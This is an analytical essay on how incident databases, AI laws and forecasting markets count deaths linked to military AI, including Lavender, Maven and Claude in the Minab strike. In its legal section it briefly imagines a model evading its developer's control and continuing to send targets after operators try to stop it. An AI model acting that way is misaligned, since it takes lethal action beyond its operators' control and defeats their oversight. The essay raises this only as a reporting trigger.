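*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". The guide's standard is somewhat stricter than the involvement test, which this wording resembles. The AI must have played an important role, though it need not be the main cause. Editors should also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, which is a loose form of the but-for test.

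The word "alleged" makes the definition easier to meet. The database records what public sources claim without judging whether they are right, so an event can qualify because a newspaper reported that AI made a difference. A strict editor could have left out the Minab strike, because the United States might have attacked the school without Maven. The database included it under a title that calls the targeting system "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. Al-Rawi's death in Iraq would be harder to include, because no source establishes what the software contributed to that strike.

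The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury to people or a violation of human rights. If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the event is an "AI hazard". An incident that kills someone is a "serious AI incident". If it also disrupts a community so badly that the community may be unable to cope using its own resources, it is an "AI disaster".

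The monitor's software applies the phrase "leads to" so loosely that AI involvement is enough for a death to count, although the phrase suggests that the AI must have made some difference. OECD's *AI-Enabled Iranian Drone Strike Kills US Soldiers in Kuwait* (2026) counts the deaths of at least four American soldiers as an AI incident because the Iranian drone was "likely using AI for navigation and targeting". The explanation of the label treats the drone itself as an AI system. By the same reasoning, most drone deaths in Ukraine would count, including those in which a pilot steered by hand until impact.

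Neither definition excludes armed forces, the deaths of soldiers or intentional harm. A strike can therefore qualify even if a person approved it and the software worked as its operators intended.

Researchers at CSET used a stricter rule when they classified part of the AI Incident Database. They counted an event as an AI harm only if the harm was directly linked to the AI system's behaviour. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show two incidents in defence, only one of which met CSET's definition, compared with 82 in information and communication. The sample has too few military entries to show much about how the rule would work in war.

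### One number for Gaza

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 672* covers four Israeli systems: Lavender, the Gospel, the tracking tool "Where's Daddy?", and the unnamed software that estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the entry, the systems may have contributed to strikes with many civilian victims, and the degree of human control remains in dispute. The entry gives no number of deaths. Nine reports accompany it, including the Israeli military's denial, which the database files as a response to the incident.

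Some of the nine reports give death tolls, but these are for the whole war. The Washington Post's *Israel offers a glimpse into the terrifying world of military AI* (2024) cites the Gaza Health Ministry's figure at the time, more than 33,000. Using that figure as the toll of Incident 672 would attribute every death in the war to four pieces of software. The closest thing to a figure for the software's share of the deaths is +972 Magazine's estimate of "thousands", which appears in another of the nine reports.

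Gaza has one entry instead of thousands because, under the guide, editors may treat a campaign as a single incident if the sources describe it as one operation by the same people with the same tools. An event within the campaign can also have its own entry if somebody has documented it independently, but editors should not create an entry for every target. Few attacks in Gaza could qualify for their own entry, because the public cannot match Lavender's list to individual strikes.

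Israel's attempt in late 2023 to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, may be an exception. One of the nine reports, a New York Times article about Israel's experiments with AI, opens with this attempt. If the article shows that AI helped to find Biari, the attack could have its own entry, with its own victims.

The database dates Incident 672 to 3 April 2024, when the press first reported on Lavender, but the bombing that the officers described had begun in October 2023. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use a publication date only as a last resort, though it may have been hard to choose another date here. A chart of the database's incidents by year would place the whole entry in 2024, even though much of the killing took place in 2023.

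Software also labels the entry by cause and type of harm, using categories developed at MIT. An earlier copy in the AI Incident Database, from when the entry had seven reports, lists a human as the main cause and classifies the incident under a lack of capability in the AI. The current version lists AI as the main cause and malicious use as the category. Both combinations are odd, because a lack of capability would normally point to the AI as the cause, and malicious use would point to people.

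Israel's conduct in 2023 had not changed between the two versions, but a researcher who used this label for the primary-cause test would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which version they downloaded. Even if the label had stayed the same, an automatic label is not a finding by a credible authority.

### The OECD's entries on Minab

In the OECD's monitor, software groups the news articles, writes each summary, and generates an explanation of why the event is an incident or a hazard. For the entry that links more than 175 deaths in Minab to Maven, the software's explanation was that AI "directly contributes to the harm" even though people made the final decisions.

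This reasoning is consistent with the OECD's definition in rejecting the autonomy test. It is weaker as an argument that AI made a difference to this strike, since a slower process might still have led to a strike on the school. A notice on the entry says not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, so it would be wrong to cite the entry as an OECD finding that AI caused the deaths.

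Other entries on the same strike show how unreliable the process can be. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) gives a toll of 165 to 180 and attributes the deaths to a system that was "reportedly" Claude. Yet the entry is labelled "AI hazard", a category for harm that has not happened, and according to its explanation there was no harm. The same explanation is attached to one of the grouped articles, an Italian report on Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. The software apparently grouped several Italian articles about Anthropic, then took the deaths from one and the label from another.

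The summary of OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) gives more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran, but the explanation discusses a contract for underwater mine detection software and classifies the event as only a hazard. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) reports that around 120 children were killed and classifies the strike as an incident, though it includes the caveat that how the military used Claude is uncertain.

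The tolls in these four entries add up to at least 620 deaths, about four times the 157 that the UN mission found. Filtering out the hazards first would not prevent double counting, because the two remaining entries describe the same children.

The wider campaign also has overlapping entries. OECD's *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026) links Claude to about 900 strikes. OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), from two days later, links Project Maven and other systems to attacks on more than a thousand targets. Both entries include the death of Iran's supreme leader. OECD's *AI Systems Used in US and Israeli Military Operations Cause Lethal Harm* (2026), dated between the two, covers Iran and Gaza together.

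New coverage can produce a new entry without any new deaths. The monitor's main entry on Lavender is OECD's *Israel's AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza Leads to Mass Civilian Casualties* (2024). Twelve days later, criticism from UN experts led to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025) followed reports about American companies that had supplied AI to Israel. It adds some new allegations, such as that faulty translations led the military to target the wrong people, but it gives no way to distinguish the victims of these alleged errors from those in the earlier entries.

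The monitor can also repeat or add to errors in the press. An Egyptian headline in the Lavender group misreported the 37,000 people on the list as dead. For another article in the group, the software wrote that Lavender had directly led to the deaths and injuries of "tens of thousands" of Palestinians, far more than the thousands of deaths +972 Magazine attributed to it.

### Counting incidents instead of deaths

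The AI Incident Database lists the strike on the school in Minab as incident 1492. Incident 1493 is an error by two chatbots, Gemini and Grok, which identified a genuine photograph of graves dug for the Minab victims as a picture of a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. Each counts as one incident on a chart of incidents per year, as does the bombing in Gaza, which involved four targeting systems.

Such charts mostly show what kinds of event people report. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a tracker based on the AI Incident Database, covers 1,600 incidents, so Gaza makes up about 0.06 per cent of the total. It reports that about half of the incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The total could therefore rise sharply because of a wave of fake videos, but barely rise in a year when AI-assisted bombing killed thousands of people.

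The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has no separate list of military cases, and whether it includes a given case depends on the editors of the AI Incident Database. Each incident has a severity rating that is meant to show scale, assigned by a language model, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Users can hide minor incidents, but the ratings don't count deaths, so two incidents with the top rating could have very different tolls. An earlier view in the tracker showed incidents that had harmed more than 1,000 people or exposed that many to risk. This is closer to a measure of scale, but many people exposed to a risk are not harmed.

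| Source | What one entry covers | Deaths | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event or a whole campaign | Sometimes in the description | Names of the systems |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles | "Death" as a type of harm, sometimes a number in the summary | The kind of task the AI performed |
| MIT tracker | One incident from the AI Incident Database | A severity score | The purpose of the system |
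| Casualty recorders | A strike or a person | A count, often with names | Usually the weapon, seldom the software |

None of these projects publishes a total for deaths caused by AI, so there is no established figure to which military deaths could be added. Anyone who wanted a total would have to make a new count and decide, for each event, whether AI's part in it was large enough to call the deaths AI-caused.

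A researcher could not easily get a total by combining registers either. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of incidents, and finds that such registers differ so much in structure and detail that their data is hard to combine. Without a shared number for each event, a strike that appears in both could be counted twice, as Minab is within the OECD's monitor alone.

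Adding a field for deaths would help, but editors would often have to leave it blank or enter a range. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable. In an older set of 100 incidents classified in the database, the people classifying them could not tell in 44 cases whether harm had occurred or had only nearly occurred.

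These gaps are worse in war because the databases depend on public sources. Atherton and McGregor warn that press freedom, language and official disclosure all affect what the database contains, and that a lack of entries does not mean a lack of incidents. The two deaths near Barisha in 2019 could hardly have been in any database while Maven's part in them was secret. In Ukraine, news articles rarely cover the death of a single soldier, and even more rarely describe the software of the drone involved.

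### What casualty recorders add

Casualty recorders have the opposite problem, because they start with the dead and seldom learn what software was in use. The Guardian cites UN data showing that 312 families in Gaza each lost more than ten members in the first month of the war, but the data don't show how many of these people died in attacks that Lavender prompted. The UN's separate count of civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine is a little more specific about the weapon, but it combines piloted drones with any that finished the attack by themselves.

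When a strike has a known date and place, the two kinds of record complement each other. Incident 1492 lists the systems that the military reportedly used and gives a toll of at least 150, while Airwars has the names and ages of the dead. Linking them would replace a press estimate with a list that anyone can check, but it would not show how much Maven contributed. This approach fails for most strikes in Gaza because Incident 672 does not identify them.

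### Proposals to record severity

Most recent proposals would make databases more consistent but would not have them count deaths. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the severity ratings that the MIT tracker uses. In Mylius's tool, a language model summarises each incident and identifies the harms. It then rates each kind of harm separately, without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had contributed to mistakes. Loss of life comes under physical harm. Mylius told Time that the database combined very different technologies without enough structure, which made trends hard to see.

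In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. On a five-point scale, two points can separate a moderate harm from a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. Mylius also found that disagreement was more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for quantified harms. This suggests that deaths could be among the easier harms to record, if the reports give a reliable toll.

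In April 2025 the tool ran on Anthropic's Claude. Incident 1492 lists Claude as one of the systems allegedly involved in the Minab strike, so if the tool still ran on Claude in 2026, Claude was helping to classify an incident that may have involved it. Human checks on the military entries would be sensible, especially since the label for the main cause of Incident 672 has already changed once.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses, so a count based on it would mix deaths with events in which nobody died.

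The change most relevant to war came in October 2026, when Atherton and McGregor published a guide clarifying that a campaign and a well-documented event within it can both have entries, which editors should link. The database could then keep Incident 672 and add individual strikes as evidence emerges, but anyone counting deaths would have to avoid counting a strike's victims twice.

The guide also has conventions for ten recurring types of case, including deepfakes, scams and service outages, but none for military targeting. CSET's classification already has a category for systems that suggest an action which a person then actively chooses to take, and Lavender and Maven both fit it. If editors applied the classification to every military entry and recorded the range of reported deaths, users could at least separate decision support from autonomous weapons before counting deaths.

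## Reporting laws: how military use is left out

Reporting to incident databases is voluntary. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain deaths to a government office. None of these laws would clearly have required anyone to report the deaths in Minab, although the EU's definition of a reportable incident closely resembles the one under which the OECD's monitor included the school strike.

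### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several harms, including a person's death. A single death is enough, even if the AI was not the only cause. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission tries to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's wherever possible, which may explain why the Act's wording is so similar to the OECD's.

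The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems from its scope in so far as somebody sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a contractor such as Palantir as well as an army. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes collected in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not alter the military clause or the definition of a serious incident.

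Deleting the military clause would not by itself make targeting software reportable. The main reporting duty, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, falls on providers of "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and critical infrastructure, but not choosing targets in war. The rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

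The military exclusion less clearly covers a separate reporting duty. Freshfields points out that companies behind general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones) must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while two nearby exclusions, for scientific research and for testing before release, mention "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer could plausibly argue that the duty still applies when a model is put to military use, because legislators would have named models in the military exclusion if they had meant to exclude them. It is also plausible that the duty does not apply, because a serious incident has to involve an AI system and the Act does not apply to systems in military use.

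### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), excludes national defence. The European Commission (2025) explains that this exclusion follows from the organisation's statute.

The convention treats national security a little differently, excluding these activities on the understanding that states will still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption". That is slightly unfair given the condition, but the condition will be hard to enforce if the rest of the convention doesn't apply. In any case, the convention sets general obligations for states,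 so a company would have to report a death only if a national law required it.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This leaves out most of the software in the four military cases, because Lavender, Maven's computer vision and a drone's target lock are specialised tools. Claude, which the American military used within Maven during the war with Iran, is the most likely to qualify.

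The three laws share a definition of "catastrophic risk". New York originally set its threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but later amended its law to match California's. The threshold is now more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

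- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A strike like the one on Minab easily exceeds the threshold, but smaller strikes cannot be added together to reach it. All three laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

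If such a risk results in actual harm, the developer must report it as a "critical safety incident". Some events below the 50-person threshold also qualify, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that causes a single death or injury.

| State | In force | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | First anonymised summary due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2027 |
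| New York | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2028 |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2029 |

The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, shows that the state's yearly summary must combine the incidents, remove identifying details and leave out anything that would compromise national security. So even if a company reported a military strike, the public might never learn which strike it was.

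### One strike under each law

Suppose an army's planners use a private company's general-purpose model to help compile a target list. An officer approves one of the targets, and the strike kills 150 civilians.

| Law | Must the developer report? | Must the army report? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, duty for high-risk systems | No | No | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
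| EU, duty for general-purpose models | Uncertain | No | The military clause mentions "AI systems" but not models |
| Council of Europe convention | No | No | National defence is outside its scope |
| California, New York and Illinois | Probably not | No | "no meaningful human oversight" |

The state laws require reports only from the developer of a frontier model, so an army that uses another developer's model has no duty to report. An army that trained its own model would probably not have to report either, at least in New York and Illinois. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must be a "person", a term that covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

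The officer's approval probably settles the matter for the developer, but none of the three laws defines "meaningful". If the officer had spent 20 seconds on the target, as some Israeli officers reportedly did with names Lavender produced, a prosecutor could argue that there was no meaningful oversight. The company would reply that approving a target is at least an "intervention".

Even if the approval didn't count, the deaths would be reportable only if what the model did would be murder if a human did it. The model in this case only helped to draw up a list. A human analyst who put a school on a target list by mistake would not normally be guilty of murder, so the same mistake by a model would probably not qualify. This condition also excludes most killing of soldiers, however autonomous the weapon. If a drone controlled by a frontier model killed 60 enemy soldiers with no human involved,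 the developer would probably have nothing to report, because a soldier who killed them in battle would not be a murderer.

The exception for federal activity has a limited effect. It covers only the American government, so it would not help a developer whose model the Israeli or Ukrainian army had used. It also covers only lawful activity. The UN mission concluded that the Minab strike was a war crime, and if a similar finding applied to the imagined strike, the exception might no longer protect the developer. Even then, the developer would have to report only if the model's conduct met one of the three descriptions, and the strike's unlawfulness would not change that conduct. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, lists lawful federal activity among the exclusions in California's law, but neither its summary nor the definition settles who decides what is lawful. The developer's own lawyers would probably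 decide first, and they would be judging the conduct of an important customer.

The developer may also not know about the strike. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the deadlines in New York and Illinois start once it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that knows as little about a strike as Anthropic's chief executive said he knew about Minab could therefore comply with these laws without ever filing a report.

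If the model in the imagined case had ordered the strike itself, without an officer's approval, the incident would meet the requirement for a lack of human oversight, but it might still not qualify because of the murder condition. If the model had kept sending targets to a weapon after its operators tried to stop it, the developer would have a much clearer duty to report, because it would have lost control of the model.

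Members of the public can also report incidents to the state offices, so a casualty recorder such as Airwars could send California a report on Minab. However, the office may choose whether to review it, and the strike would still have to meet the definition.

### Why legislators left the military out

The preamble to the AI Act gives two reasons for the military exclusion, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The first is that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. The second is that defence policy is subject to public international law, which the preamble calls "the more appropriate legal framework".

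The EU did not create a reporting duty for armies because of the division of powers, but each member state could still create one for its own army. The boundary is also less clear than the preamble implies. Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, notes that negotiators agreed the exclusion late in the talks and that a future court ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier EU case law. It also warns that national security, which the Act excludes, can be hard to tell apart from public security.

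The findings at the start of California's law give no reason for the federal exception. It most likely exists because American states have very little power to regulate what the federal government does in war. They have more power over companies, which may be why the exception covers lawful federal activity but doesn't exempt every company that sells to the Pentagon.

Secrecy is another common reason to exempt armed forces. A report explaining how software found a target could help an enemy hide others. This is a good reason not to publish every report immediately, but a weaker reason to require no reports at all, because the state laws already keep incident reports from the public and let companies redact the safety documents they publish when national security requires it.

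Simply removing the exclusion would also create a practical problem. The EU's definition of a serious incident does not distinguish between intended and accidental deaths, so a drone strike that killed the soldier its pilot aimed at could count as one. Regulators expecting reports of defective products would then receive reports of weapons that worked as intended. A reporting duty for war would need its own definition of a serious incident, perhaps limited to civilian deaths or to errors that software helped cause.

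The main objection to the exclusions is that legislators have left military deaths out of the civilian reporting system without creating a public equivalent. International law may well be the better framework for judging whether a strike was lawful, but the public would not learn from such judgements how often AI contributes to deaths.

### What military law requires instead

Military law requires armed forces to examine their weapons and investigate some deaths. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though American policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

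These reviews would add little to a count of deaths. They take place before a weapon is in use, so they can identify a risk but not the people who later die. It is also debatable whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon or a means of warfare. Article 36 does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a system like Lavender or Maven was reviewed, or what the reviewers thought of its error rate.

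Investigations after a strike come closer to producing the information needed to count these deaths. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people who have committed grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of civilians. Because this duty concerns suspected crimes, it may not apply to an honest mistake, and it does not require a government to publish its evidence. Pentagon policy directs commands to assess civilian harm even when nobody suspects a crime. But such an assessment can end without establishing whether AI was used, as al-Rawi's case shows.

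Of the armed forces in the four cases, the American military has the clearest duty to publish. Congress requires an annual report on civilians killed in American operations, with an unclassified version for the public. The report for 2026 should include the people killed in the Minab strike, but the Pentagon could meet its duty to Congress without mentioning Maven, even if the inquiry into that strike stays unpublished.

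## Forecasting questions: which war deaths would count

The American state laws treat an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. People who forecast AI disasters mostly use larger numbers, from 100 deaths to a tenth of humanity. They also have to decide in advance what counts as AI causing the deaths. The organisers of the best-documented forecast considered the war in Ukraine when writing their rules and explicitly excluded the AI drones used there.

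### The warning-shot questions

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. At the start, the 11 people in the "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a median estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), gave a median of 0.1 per cent. For eight weeks the groups looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

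Two of the events on their list were deadly or costly disasters caused by AI. The simpler question, "warning shot", was whether an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. The other, "escalating warning shots", had two stages. AI would first have to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, and then, within three years, kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage.

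| Question | Time spent on the forecast | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | about 10 minutes | 17% | 3% |
| Escalating warning shots | about 10 minutes | 9% | 0.2% |
| Escalating warning shots | at least an hour | 5% | 0.25% |

Judging by the quick forecasts, the groups disagreed even more about what would follow a first disaster than about whether one would happen. Almost any event large enough for the second stage would also count as a simple warning shot, so dividing the second-stage median by the warning-shot median gives a rough chance of escalation after a warning shot. That chance is about one in two for the concerned group and one in 15 for the sceptics. Each median comes from only 11 people, so these ratios are very approximate.

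The study's organisers wanted questions whose answers would be evidence about extinction. After an hour's thought, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe to 1.3 per cent if the two-stage disaster happened. The concerned group was less consistent. Its median for the same condition was 37 per cent in the quick forecast, well above its starting point, but 17 per cent in the longer one, below that starting point. Individual answers in that group ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. One sceptic said that a more limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm.

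War appears elsewhere on the list as something that might make AI more dangerous, not as a way for AI to kill people. One question was whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would formally be at war with each other for a year or more. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe was 40 per cent if that happened and 19 per cent if it did not.

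### Why the Ukrainian drones would not count

On 10 May 2023 the organisers added a clarification to the hour-long version of the two-stage question. They wanted to count harm from AI acting autonomously, or harm that would have been impossible without major advances in AI. Harm from AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, "since similar violence could plausibly have happened without the AI technology". Deaths would count if a terrorist used AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon than would otherwise have been available.

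The organisers were applying a but-for test, with autonomous action by AI as a second way to qualify. In the bioweapon example, which counts, the terrorist would also decide to kill and would intend the deaths, so neither human decision-making nor intent explains why the organisers excluded the drones.

A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, would make the final decision. For the answer to be "yes", more than 80 per cent of the panel would have to believe that the event would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. That means at least nine members of a panel of ten, or every member of a panel of five, would have to agree.

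The panel would have to believe that the event "would not have occurred" without the AI, which Rosenberg and colleagues define in brackets to mean that it would not have passed the thresholds. Suppose a bombing campaign kills 12,000 people, and the panel thinks it would have killed 9,000 without new AI. It would pass the first stage, because AI pushed the toll over 10,000. A larger campaign that kills 50,000 people and would have killed 20,000 without new AI would not pass, even though AI added ten times as many deaths.

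The panel's test also depends on how recent the AI system is. Project Maven was in use by early 2018, and Israel's AI-assisted target "machine" was producing targets in 2021. If the systems used in Gaza were essentially the ones Israel had before 2023, the deaths there would not count under that test, even if everyone agreed that software had greatly increased them. Claude, which became part of the Maven Smart System in late 2024, would be recent enough.

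It is also unclear whether the words "within a 3-day period" in the two-stage question apply to the deaths or only to the amount of damage, which they directly follow. If they apply only to the damage, a "series of related events" could kill 10,000 people over several months and still be large enough for the first stage. A second clarification, on 16 May, says that damage means economic damage, such as the cost of a natural disaster, and not a fall in a company's share price. Heavy bombing can destroy a billion dollars' worth of buildings quickly, so a military campaign could conceivably meet the first stage's damage threshold before its death threshold.

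The simpler question has none of these rules. A participant who gave a warning shot a 17 per cent or 3 per cent chance had ten minutes and no written definition of "cause". Some may have been thinking of drones and others only of an AI that escapes human control, so quoting the 17 per cent as a forecast that excludes the war in Ukraine would be a mistake.

### Three markets with three rules

People on the prediction site Manifold bet play money on whether something will happen, and the site turns their bets into a probability. Anyone can write a question, and the person who writes it usually decides the answer. Three of these questions would treat deaths in war very differently.

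Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035* is the most open to military cases, because it lists weapons among the systems that could qualify and covers deliberate deaths as well as accidents. The AI must be "a primary cause" of the deaths, according to an official report or a major news organisation. People may share the responsibility, but the source must not attribute the deaths to human error alone.

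The market does not require an autonomous weapon. An AI can qualify by giving a specific operational decision that people follow, if the source cites that decision as a main cause of the deaths. A name on Lavender's list or a target that Maven recommended could easily fit this description. The deaths may also come from "a clearly linked chain of incidents", so no single strike has to kill 1,000 people.

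A trader who bet "yes" linked to a New York Times article about AI weapons in Ukraine and wrote that such weapons would probably kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. So at least one person was betting on the kind of deaths that the Forecasting Research Institute had excluded. In December 2025 the market's probability was 70 per cent, but apparently only three people had traded.

That month another user asked whether deaths from a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if they gradually added up to 1,000, and the creator said yes. If crashes in different cities form one chain because the cars use the same AI, then separate drone strikes with the same target-lock software presumably do too. The creator has not said so, and the market's written rules allow a good-faith judgement in borderline cases.

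Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a lower threshold but a stricter test for causation. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths are enough, as are 50 deaths and $500 million of other damage. All the damage must come from a single event. The incident must be a direct consequence of what the AI decided, did or produced, and it "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved".

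One of the creator's five qualifying examples is a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened under manual control. Since this is only an example, the rules don't formally exclude every intended strike. But another clarification, from February 2025, makes decision support unlikely to qualify, because it excludes events where people use AI merely as a research assistant and the AI has no overall control of planning the disaster. The system must also be a "sufficiently advanced" model, which rules out simple, narrow software such as speech recognition. Target lock and Lavender's scoring could well be too narrow.

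About 70 people had apparently traded in this market by July 2025, which makes it the most useful of the three as a measure of opinion. They gave a 34 per cent chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. Plane crashes, collapsed buildings and cyberattacks could also qualify, so these figures do not show how likely the traders thought a military accident was.

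The third market, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, covers deaths caused by an AI acting in ways its operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted. If the operators knew of the risk and ignored it, the deaths do not count. The market also excludes deaths that result from human decisions when AI is "merely" a tool or assistant, and the creator gives war as the example.

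The reference to war is probably not meant to exclude every death in a war. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly attacked a city, the deaths could count because they would not result from a human decision in the ordinary sense. But deaths like those in Gaza or Minab would not count, however many there were, because officers chose to use the software, people approved the strikes, and the risk of bad data was known.

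Unusually, this market adds together deaths from incidents involving different AI systems, counting them towards the same million if the incidents happen within 365 days. In February 2026, when it apparently had eight traders, the market put the chance of a million deaths by 2030 at 3 per cent and the chance that this would not happen by 2100 at 22 per cent.

The three probabilities can't be combined into one forecast, because the traders were betting on different things. Someone who expected AI drones to kill thousands of soldiers but expected no AI to escape human control could sensibly bet "yes" in the first market and "never" in the third.

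### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, used a far higher threshold. To count as an AI catastrophe, an event had to kill more than 10 per cent of people alive, or about 800 million, within five years. The total number of deaths in Gaza since October 2023, from any cause, is less than one ten-thousandth of that. A separate question on extinction included any outcome in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000.

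The superforecasters' median estimate for the 10 per cent catastrophe was 0.01 per cent by 2030 and 2.13 per cent by 2100. Disagreement about Lavender or Ukrainian drones would not affect how these questions resolve, because the deaths are too few under any definition of cause.

The tournament's rules are still useful for thinking about cause. Its question on nuclear weapons used a but-for test in which forecasters were to imagine that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. The weapons counted as the cause of a catastrophe only if their failure would have made it dramatically less likely and they had been substantially involved within the year before it.

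The same failure check gives different answers for different strikes in Gaza. Without Lavender, the army could still have tried to kill senior commanders, but bombing junior fighters at home on the same scale would have been much harder. The check therefore works better for a particular use of the software than for the war as a whole.

Metaculus also uses the 10 per cent threshold in its series of questions on global catastrophes. One of them is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to a failure of an AI system. The word "failure" suggests something close to the unintended-harm test. A weapon that killed hundreds of millions of people as its operators intended might not qualify, although one could argue that any such outcome was a failure of some kind. Metaculus has sometimes used a much lower threshold. In its earlier question about an autonomous assassination, which resolved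 "no", one death would have been enough, but the weapon had to act autonomously.

The tournament provides little evidence so far of how well people can predict deaths from AI. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the results so far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers. These concern short-term matters such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, so a forecaster could do well on all of them and still be badly wrong about how AI will kill people, if it does.

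### The forecasts that were about weapons

Some people predicted deaths from military AI, but they seldom wrote their predictions as questions with dates and thresholds. The best-known prediction came in a July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. The organisation behind the letter, the Future of Life Institute, still lists an arms race in autonomous weapons among the major risks that AI already poses.

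The letter said that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". It said that if any major military power developed them, an arms race would be virtually inevitable, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. It also predicted that they would eventually reach terrorists and dictators, and called them ideal for assassinations, controlling populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.

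The prediction about timing has held up fairly well. Turkey's Kargu-2, a drone with an advertised autonomous mode, was in Libya by 2020, five years after the letter. The first well-documented deaths from a drone that apparently chose its own target came in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, 11 years after the letter. That drone missed the target, so even this case is better evidence that someone tried to build a working weapon than that they succeeded.

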